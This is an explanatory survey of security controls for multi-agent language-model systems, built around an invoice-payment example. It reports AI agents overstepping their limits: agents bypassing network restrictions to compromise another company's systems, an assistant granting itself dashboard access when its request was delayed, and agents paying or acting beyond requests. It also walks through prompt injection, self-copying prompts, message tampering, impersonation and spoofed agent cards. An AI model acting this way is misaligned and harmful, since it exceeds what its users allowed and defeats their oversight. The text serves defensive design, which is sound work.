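# Security controls for multi-agent language-model systems: user confirmation, provenance tracking and message signing

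## How multi-agent systems act, and where they can be attacked

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that acts on some of that text. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as input, and this repeats until the task ends. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through direct messages, shared files or work that one agent hands to the next.

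Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, consulted online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms. They found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026 outside programming, where coding products start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Security researchers study multi-agent systems separately because agents that are each safe alone can combine into an unsafe system. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call this problem non-compositional.

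### From request to payment

The program that runs the agents, carries their messages and executes their actions is the framework (many papers call it the harness). Take a purchasing assistant with three agents: an orchestrator, an invoice reader and a payments agent. An employee attaches a supplier's invoice for $4,200 and types "please pay this". The supplier's real bank account ends in 2210. If all goes well, the run looks like this:

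1. The framework gives the request to the orchestrator, the agent that receives the user's request and divides it up.
2. The orchestrator produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that the framework run some function. This one requests the invoice reader. The framework starts that subagent with its own instructions and its own separate conversation.
3. The invoice reader produces a tool call to open the PDF. The framework opens the file and adds its text to the reader's conversation. The reader writes a short report, which the framework delivers to the orchestrator.
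4. The orchestrator writes a message to the payments agent: pay $4,200 to the account ending 2210.
5. The payments agent produces a tool call that names the payment function, the amount and the account. The framework calls the bank.

Step 5 is a write action, a tool call that changes something outside the model. The payments agent only writes a few lines of structured text, and no money moves unless the framework acts on them. The framework is therefore a natural place for a security check. Ordinary code can compare an account number with a list of approved ones and get the same answer every time, however persuasive the invoice is.

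*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and sending every action it requests through a checker outside the model. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) provides some experimental support. It describes a four-agent pipeline in which one agent, the Validator, read a retrieved document containing a forged approval. When the code included an authorisation check, the pipeline carried out no unsafe action, even though the attack still compromised the Validator's judgement every time.

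However, the check has to cover every route to the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but ran the network command "ping" without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that ping performs.

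### Instructions and data in one stream

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, trace the problem of models acting on text in an invoice to the form in which a model receives a conversation. Software combines everything, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results, into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Reserved tokens mark where each message begins, and a label after the marker gives its source (user, assistant or tool). Outside text cannot contain a reserved token, because the software breaks a typed imitation into ordinary tokens. The label after the most recent reserved token therefore reliably identifies the source of any text.

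Models do not reliably learn that rule. In ordinary training data, the reserved tokens, writing style and layout nearly always agree, so a model that infers the source from style (short requests come from users, structured data comes from tools) does as well as one that relies on the tokens. The cues disagree when an attacker forges some of them. Edelman and colleagues put fake user messages, complete with imitation markers, into tool results, and compared how often models carried out a malicious task planted there and the same task requested by the real user. On part of AgentDojo, a test environment for such attacks, Claude Opus 5 followed 28.6% of the requests from the user and 29.7% of those planted in tool results, so the source made essentially no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, following 34.8% from the user and 22.0% from tool results. These tests let the attacker insert any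 characters, including ones a well-designed tool would filter out, so the figures measure the models' confusion about the source more than the risk in any particular product. More training may not fix this quickly. In a toy model, Edelman and colleagues found that training against imitated style made the model more susceptible to imitated structure.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting text in content that an agent reads, worded so that the model obeys it as an instruction. Suppose a line of small grey type under the total on the $4,200 invoice says that the bank details have changed and that payment should go to the account ending 7745. The invoice reader cannot avoid the line, because its task is to read the invoice.

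That line may not even need to work as an instruction. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forgeries in a folder of files and had agents answer two-choice questions from it. Explicit instructions to automated readers failed in every setting they tried, while false records often succeeded. When Claude Opus 5 searched the folder itself, in Claude Code, it adopted the answer from a set of mutually supporting forgeries on 1 of 180 questions. When it delegated the search to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, the system adopted that answer on 75 of 180, and with a second Opus 5 as the subagent, on none. Each forgery had two detectable flaws: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line. Opus 5 pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs when it opened the file itself, but Haiku's summaries mentioned it in only 96,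 so the orchestrator often worked from a report that omitted the warning.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. When Wang and Mannby removed both signs of forgery from a fake correction notice, Opus 5 reading alone adopted the false answer on 175 of 180 questions, and delegation made no real difference. This result is more worrying for the purchasing assistant, because a wrong account number looks exactly like a right one. However, the questions concerned a fictional story, and the attack did not transfer to a code repository, where checking a claim takes one search. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues on theoretical grounds that even a model that never followed outside instructions could pass poisoned data into a tool call, so the digits 7745 can reach the bank without any model following an outside instruction.

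### Four threats to the payment

An attacker's options depend a good deal on their position relative to the system. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works, distinguishes four positions: outside the system, supplying content that it reads; at the user's interface; inside, controlling one of the agents; and underneath, controlling shared parts such as the message router or stored memory. The purchasing assistant faces threats from several of these positions, and one that involves no attacker.

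Injecting content into a tool result requires the least from an attacker, who only has to get an agent to read a document. The line on the invoice is an example. An early study, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), showed that such text can also reach agents that never open outside documents. The planted prompt told the first agent to drop its task, do whatever part of the attack suited its tools, and repeat the entire prompt in its output for the next agent. In one scenario, a document reader passed the prompt to a database agent, which added personal records, and then to a coding agent, which wrote the code to send those records to the attacker. When each agent saw only part of the message history, injections that did not copy themselves had difficulty getting past the second agent. Self-copying injections still spread, though their success rate was about 20% lower than when agents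 shared the full history. The study used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long superseded, and the resistance to explicit instructions that Wang and Mannby found suggests that such a blunt prompt would work less well today.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes a later, subtler attack called control-flow hijacking, which manipulates the information that agents use to coordinate their work. Yang and colleagues trace a typical case in which outside content enters the system, trusted agents relay it, and an agent that can run code or send email acts on it. Each handoff looks proper to the agent that receives it. In the purchasing assistant, the orchestrator's message "pay $4,200 to the account ending 7745" would carry the orchestrator's authority but would not show that the instruction came from the PDF. This is an instance of boundary laundering, in which one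 agent's untrusted data reaches another agent as a trusted instruction.

An attacker who alters messages between agents can succeed even when every agent and every document is sound. If the invoice reader reports 2210 and someone on the network changes it to 7745, the orchestrator acts on 7745. He, Lin and colleagues (2025) named this attack Agent-in-the-Middle in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*. Their attacker could read and change only the messages reaching one agent, and knew the task but not the system's internal layout. A separate language model wrote the manipulations, judging after each exchange how well the last one had worked and revising it. With GPT-4o throughout, the attack succeeded in 40.7% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the task, the goal and how the agents were connected. Making the system refuse all work was generally easier than making it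 change a correct answer. The attack requires access to messages in transit. He and colleagues considered agents on different servers, and a system that runs in one process on one machine offers much less to intercept.

Percentages like these cannot be compared directly across studies. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works on evaluation and found that 13 computed an attack success rate, but these works defined success differently and measured it over different sets of cases. They also found that only six of the 21 works testing attacks with a single-agent counterpart ran a single agent for comparison. The other 15 do not show whether the extra agents made things worse.

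When an attacker impersonates an agent, the message arrives unaltered but comes from a false sender. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents often establish identity from conversational context and role descriptions, which an attacker can imitate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which impersonating an agent's human owner took little effort. The agent, on the chat service Discord, detected an impostor in its usual channel by checking the account's user ID. When the same impostor used the owner's display name in a different channel, the agent accepted it and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access.

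The risk grows when agents belong to different companies. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, has each agent publish an Agent Card, a file describing its identity, skills and address. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak* that these details are only the publisher's own claims, that signing the card is optional, and that identity is not passed along when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) describe how an attacker can register a domain and publish a deceptive card, or break into a legitimate provider and replace its card. If the purchasing assistant found an outside payments agent through such a card, the orchestrator would read the attacker's description of the agent before any payment began. Publishing cards is still a new practice, at least on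 the public internet, where Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and collected 310 cards.

Finally, an agent can exceed its task with no attacker present. The payments agent might be asked to pay one invoice, find two more in the same folder, and pay those as well. The company would lose money even though every message was authentic. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a much more serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, bypassed network restrictions and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face without any outside attacker directing them.

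### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Altered messages and false identities troubled computer networks long before language models, and cryptography has standard tools for both.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public function computes from any input. The widely used SHA-256 turns a one-line message or an entire disk into 256 bits. Changing one digit of the account number in a message produces a completely different-looking hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who rewrites the message can also compute a new hash to match. The hash therefore reveals tampering only if the recipient gets it through a channel the attacker cannot alter.

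With a shared-key authentication code, the sender and recipient hold the same secret key *k*. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) for the message *m*, and the recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Without *k*, an attacker cannot produce a valid tag. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If all three purchasing agents share a key, a valid tag shows only that one of them sent the message.

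A digital signature uses two matching keys. The signer uses a private key *sk* to sign a message *m*, computing *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the signature matches both that key and that exact message. Verification requires no secret, so an auditor or another company's agent can check signatures without being able to forge them. The signer must keep *sk* secret, and the recipient needs a trustworthy way to learn whose public key it is.

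Three families of control can stand between the invoice and the bank, and each provides different information about the $4,200. User confirmation pauses a write action until a person approves or refuses it, which shows whether someone agreed to the action. In provenance tracking, the framework keeps a label on each piece of data, which shows where a value came from. Signing the messages between agents shows who sent a message and whether it arrived unaltered.

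## Asking the user before a write action

Many people have met user confirmation in a coding assistant that asks before running a command. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs. They treat this as evidence that people are a more reliable check than automated judgement. I think this reads too much into adoption figures, since an approval prompt is also one of the easiest controls to add.

 

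Even if users judge requests well, pausing for their approval protects the company only if the system then runs the action they approved.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the payments agent produces a tool call to pay $4,200 to the account ending 2210. In a well-built system, the following happens next:

1. The framework looks up the payment function, finds that it is a write action, and holds the call.
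2. It saves the call and the state of the run to disk, and suspends the payments agent.
3. It builds an approval screen from the saved call, showing the amount and the account.
4. The employee presses "approve" on a page that the framework controls. The answer goes straight to the framework, without passing through any conversation that an agent can write to.
5. The framework checks that the call it is about to run matches the one it showed.
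6. It marks the approval as used and calls the bank once.
7. It records what it showed, who approved it and what the bank returned.

Products often fall short at step 4. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) examined four agent platforms and found that all of them took approvals inside the agent's execution or conversation, where the agent may be able to supply the answer itself. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a stricter design in which a component outside the agent writes the question and accepts only the exact reply "CONFIRM". Any other text goes back to ordinary conversation. For riskier actions, the framework can require something the agent cannot produce, such as a signature from a passkey on the employee's phone.

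Step 7 can also fail without stopping the action. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from an open-source web publishing project, describes a function meant to record each approval. If that failed, the function logged a warning and let execution continue, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it. *Janus* (2026) avoids this by storing the evidence durably before the action takes effect.

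### Binding the approval to the action

A framework that records only "the employee approved run 318" can pay an account that nobody approved. For example, the employee might approve a payment to account 2210, and an agent might then reread the invoice and change the account to 7745 before the payment runs. The framework would find a valid approval for run 318 and pay account 7745.

The remedy is to tie the approval to a hash of the exact call. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway, a separate program between the agents and their tools, that does this. It first rewrites the call in a canonical form *c*, so that differences in spacing or field order cannot affect the result. This form includes the tool, every argument, the user, the session and an expiry time. The gateway then computes

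*h* = SHA-256(*c*)

and stores *h* with the approval. If the agent later sends arguments that produce a different hash, the gateway refuses to run anything. If the hashes match, it executes its own stored copy of the call.

In scripted attacks, changing the arguments after approval or reusing an old approval worked every time against approvals tied only to a run or session, and never against the gateway. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the design should produce this result. The gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to hold a call and 3.4 to verify an approval, excluding network time and the time the person took to decide.

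Every implementation must produce the same canonical form. Kodathala and colleagues found that a Microsoft toolkit wrote decimal numbers in Python's own format, so a checker written in another language would have computed different hashes for three of five sample numbers. This mistake blocks legitimate actions, which is safer than allowing unapproved ones.

Tsipursky argues in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that any material change to an approved action should require a new decision. In his example, an employee approves a purchase of machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the shipping destination. A hash is stricter, because even correcting a typo in the payment reference cancels the approval. This causes some unnecessary prompts, but the framework needs no rule for which changes are material. European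 payment rules are narrower. Gervais explains in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for approval* that they tie the authentication code for a remote electronic payment to the amount and payee, so changing either invalidates the code.

An approval also needs to expire. Otherwise the employee might approve a payment on Monday, get no response, pay the supplier by hand, and find on Thursday that the agent has paid as well. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example limit for a narrowly defined action. But elapsed time is only a rough guide to whether the circumstances still hold. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also ties each confirmation to a revision number for the data behind the decision. If a colleague marked the invoice as paid a minute after the approval, the revision number would no longer match.

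Making an approval single-use is hard because it may be unclear whether the action happened. If a call to the bank times out, for example, trying again could pay the supplier twice. *LEANGUARD* reserves the operation before the tool runs, so the operation cannot repeat while its outcome is unknown. In *Agenra* (2026), even a failed call uses up its permit, and another attempt needs fresh approval. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a more convenient option in which the receiving service detects an identical retry and returns the original tracking number without acting again. This works only if that service supports it.

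The framework should also keep the record of used approvals outside the saved run. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent frameworks, and in five of them, rolling a run back to an earlier state and resuming it made an approved action execute twice. In eight of the frameworks, they could measure whether an approval was tied to a specific action, and in four of those, someone could change the action after it was approved.

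None of this helps if the account was already 7745 when the screen appeared. The hash then ties the approval to the wrong account, and the payment goes through unless the employee notices.

### How much to approve at once

A framework can ask about one call at a time, or let a single decision cover more:

| What the user approves | Example | Next prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Pay $4,200 to the account ending 2210 | The next write action |
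| A whole plan | Read the invoice, match it to the order, pay the total | When the plan changes |
| A category for the session | Pay up to $5,000 to the account ending 2210 | Outside those limits, or in a new session |
| A standing rule | Always ask before paying a new account | Whenever the rule calls for one |

Approving every call gives the user the closest control, but Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task in Claude Code can trigger dozens of prompts. Plan approval replaces many of these prompts with one decision, but the agent may not know the important details when it writes the plan. For example, it has no account number to include until it opens the invoice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorising limited exploration first and asking separately for any further access. The purchasing assistant could read the invoice freely, then ask about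 the payment once it had the details.

The safety of approving a category of actions depends on which details can vary. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway lets a user tick "allow similar", after which only the amount (up to a cap) and short free text may change. The recipient and account stay fixed, and the permission has a maximum number of uses, a total spending limit and an expiry time. Even so, a careless approval can do more harm with this option because it also covers later uses. In a simulation with an approver who accepted 30% of requests unread, an attack that tried to redirect a later action succeeded 30% of the time without the option and 70% with it.

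Spending thresholds need a running total too. A rule that allows payments under $500 without approval would allow the $4,200 to go out in nine smaller payments. The gateway's default policy therefore adds up a user's write actions and requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

Standing rules can save the user the most effort, though *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a rule to "ask" still leaves the user to decide each case. A rule that suits one case may not suit a later one, and removing it can be difficult. In *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, two permissions can overlap, so deleting one may not remove access that the other also grants.

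Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two of those six allowed it only between sessions. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one of these, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder after granting it.

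The labels on the settings were not always accurate either. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had inferred permission from the user's request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail freely. Michael and Roesner could only observe these closed products from outside, and the vendors may have changed them since.

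### What the user sees

An attacker may influence the text on the approval screen, so the framework should build the screen from the actual call, not from an agent's description of it.

The raw call is complete but can be hard to read. An employee who sees "amount=420000" has to know that the bank's function counts in cents. A description of the effect, such as "pays $4,200 to an account you have never paid before", is much easier to judge. It can also state whether the action is reversible, which mattered to the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). But the framework has to translate the call correctly, and a short description may omit something important, such as a blind-copied recipient of an email. Kodathala and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their screen lists every recipient in the title, flags first-time recipients, and gives the exact arguments below. The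 agent's explanation sits in a separate box marked as untrusted.

For a change to a file, a difference view shows which lines the agent would add and remove. The equivalent for an email is a preview of the draft. In the student study *Assistant or Actor?*

In a 2026 study, almost all participants were unhappy with an email task because the agent sent the message without showing it first. *Assistant or Actor?* recommends a preview before any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. A diff view shows the changes to a script's text, but not what the script will do when it runs.

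Even a complete and accurate view of one action may not reveal that it breaks the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Injected text makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

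Hossain and colleagues' approval screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact transfer, and explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. To trace this origin, the framework records which files went into making each new file. In a small study, people approved fewer unsafe requests with this screen than with a short description, although its advantage over a chronological log of the same facts was uncertain. The screen also depends on the records behind it. In a separate test of 120 violations, the monitoring software detected 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on six. They argue that the screen should show when evidence is missing.

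### When a subagent asks

In a multi-agent system, the user asked to confirm an action may know very little about how the request arose. The employee typed "please pay this" to the orchestrator. Some minutes later, the payments agent requests approval to send $4,200 to the account ending 7745. The employee has not seen the invoice reader's conversation or the orchestrator's instructions, and may not know that a payments agent exists. The confirmation screen can be accurate in every detail and still not show that the account number came from a line of small grey type in the PDF.

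Sending the question to the right person and the answer back to the right agent is the easier part of user confirmation. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, uses one component to handle requests from all running agents. Each request has its own identifier, which the component uses to return the answer to the waiting agent. Several agents can therefore wait at once without coordinating with each other.

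Supplying the missing context is harder. The framework could ask the orchestrator to explain the request, but a model's summary may omit the detail that matters, as Haiku's often did in Wang and Mannby's experiment. Since the framework carries every message, it could instead attach the user's original words and the chain of agents that led to the request. Showing which document the account number came from would require provenance tracking.

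Another way to reduce prompts is to let agents inherit permissions. In *Sema Code* (2026), a framework for coding agents, subagents inherit the permission limits of the agent that started them. This would be risky in the purchasing assistant because if the orchestrator had permission to make payments, the invoice reader would have it too, and the invoice reader is the agent most exposed to hostile text. Limits can also be lost when agents delegate work. If the employee says "pay only if it matches the order" and the orchestrator shortens this to "pay the invoice", the payments agent does not receive the condition. The framework therefore needs to store such limits separately and check them itself.

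### What the framework must supply

Everything above depends on the framework recognising a write action. This is simple for a function that only makes payments, but much harder for a tool that can run any command, as the ping flaw in Claude Code showed. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway asks for approval whenever a tool lacks a declared list of arguments, and it flags commands that contain code to run. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system for agents that write their own programs, which scans the finished code for calls to sensitive tools and pauses if it finds one. A scan could miss a call that the program assembles only as it runs, so it is safer to check again when the tool receives the call.

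The framework must also be able to pause and resume later, perhaps after a restart. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the full call, including its parameters and risk assessment, and resumes from it after approval. It also notifies the agent that the request is pending, so the agent can do other work. *Sema Code* instead suspends the agent until an answer arrives. Letting agents continue avoids holding up the whole system for one payment, but another agent might cancel the order while the payment is waiting. The framework should therefore repeat its checks after the employee approves.

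Several agents can also send a user more confirmation requests than the user can read. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges duplicates, and locks out a requester after three refusals. None of the seven frameworks in which they could measure this limited the number of requests within a run.

If nobody answers, the safest default is to let the request expire and treat it as refused. An overnight job may then fail, so some organisations will want to name a backup approver. The agent also needs a clear result to report to the user, because a model trying to be helpful may otherwise look for another way to finish. Biometric Update describes a test, with no attacker involved, in which an assistant was supposed to file requests for access to a dashboard. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was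 the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant access itself. The application that controls the dashboard has to also refuse that call, whatever the agent's reason for making it.

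## How well people and automated reviewers judge actions

When the approval screen for the $4,200 payment appears, the employee has to notice that the account ends in 7745, not 2210. Most of the data on how people answer approval requests comes from coding assistants, whose users see far more of them than someone paying invoices. The largest study also comes from Anthropic, which wants to replace most of the prompts with an automated reviewer. That interest is a reason to look closely at how the company obtained its numbers, though it does not make them wrong.

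### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless.

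Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of the actions it asks them to approve. A plan is easier to read than a shell command, and it usually arrives while the user still has the task in mind. But people also reject safe plans because they want something different, so the gap overstates how much more attention they pay to plans.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do most of what a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

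*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could tick several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably overstate their care. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, considerably more than the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully.

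About three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at requests they did not expect. This gives some support to asking users to confirm only write actions.

### One dangerous command among many

Approval rates cannot show how often people catch bad actions, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions were bad. Anthropic tried to measure this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then gave the same commands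 to auto mode, its automated reviewer.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. People's rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

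A person checking after the reviewer would have added very little. People stopped six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. People and the reviewer seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands, although six cases are limited evidence.

This counts against Wang, Li and Tian's view that people are the more reliable check. It also suggests that people are less careful than the simulated approver in Kodathala and colleagues' experiment, which accepted 30% of requests unread.

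The study has serious limits. Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers were not risking their own code. Each saw only one planted command, so a miss could reflect general carelessness or a single lapse. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who met the command early. A reviewer could have scored 1,053 out of 1,053 by blocking everything, and the announcement gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in this experiment.

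The testers were probably not the better judges, given 800 commands against 6. But 13.6% is a poor estimate for a bookkeeper who sees one payment request a day and would have to explain it if $4,200 went missing.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't measure how common such harm is overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

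### Why people approve

Sometimes a confirmation prompt omits what the user needs to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files between February 2024 and March 2026: 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers developed categories by hand from 100 reports, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its output.

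Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on some form of automatic approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved data that the user could not fully recover.

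Public reports over-represent dramatic failures and omit approvals that went well, so Zhong and colleagues' counts do not give an error rate for users. Within the reports, though, users contributed to failures much less often than flaws in the framework, which were a factor in 218 reports, or mistakes by the model, which were a factor in 168.

One proposed remedy is to ask users for approval later and show them more of what the agent did. The YoloFS filesystem keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed on hold for the user to reject. This works for files because changes to them can be delayed. YoloFS still has to ask before an agent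 reads a secret key, since nobody can undo a leak, and it could not reverse a bank payment.

People also approve actions that go beyond their request, even when the prompt describes those actions clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary, and seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group had to approve each action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. A third group wrote standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

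| | Approve each action | Model filters first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model filter flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. In the group with standing rules, 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", and people approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that these rules referred to them. Only 10 of the group's 35 participants chose "never" for private data, although none of the day's tasks required it. Keeping the choice open was reasonable, because they could not know in advance what the tasks would require, but they then said yes when asked.

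Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people who reviewed actions individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which plenty of travellers would welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that they were away. The study counts both as overreach. No real money or data was at stake, and the researcher recruited part of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. That group's shortfall against individual approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but its shortfall against the model filter did not. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a permission system works.

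The usual approval buttons may also give users poor options. "Allow once" soon leads to another prompt, while "always allow" can cover every later use of a tool, whatever the arguments. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, which offers choices in between. For each call, it works out what the agent would read, where the result would go, how sensitive the data is and what effect the action would have. A user who approves a search can also allow later searches in one folder, and ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent searches elsewhere.

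Sixteen people used both ConLeash and an ordinary prompt. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. They also wrote prohibitions in their own words, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of 48. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to turn into rules. Before the study, 13 of the 16 had said that they use "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The experiment shows that such people will accept a narrower permission when offered one. It is less clear whether they choose the right limits, and 16 volunteers are too few to settle that.

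### Claude Code's auto mode

An automated reviewer could try to predict what the user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various scenarios, and trained a system to predict their answers. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall, and its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time. But the participants often granted too much or too little, and a system that imitates them will repeat those mistakes. High agreement with users also doesn't require judging each action, since a predictor that approved everything would agree with Claude Code's users 97% of the time.

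Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, instead judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Ordinary code handles most calls before they reach the reviewer. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do edits to project files, which version control can reverse. The user's narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, file operations elsewhere on the machine and requests to start subagents.

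The reviewer is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and it works in two stages:

1. It reads the material and produces a single token, to block or allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "allow", the action runs.
2. If the answer is "block", the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%.

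The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The framework removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent cannot argue for its own action with a claim such as "the user already approved this". It also removes tool results, because injected text arrives in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to upload the project's passwords to a web address. The reviewer never reads the file, but it receives the tool call that uploads the passwords and can block the call because the user never requested it.

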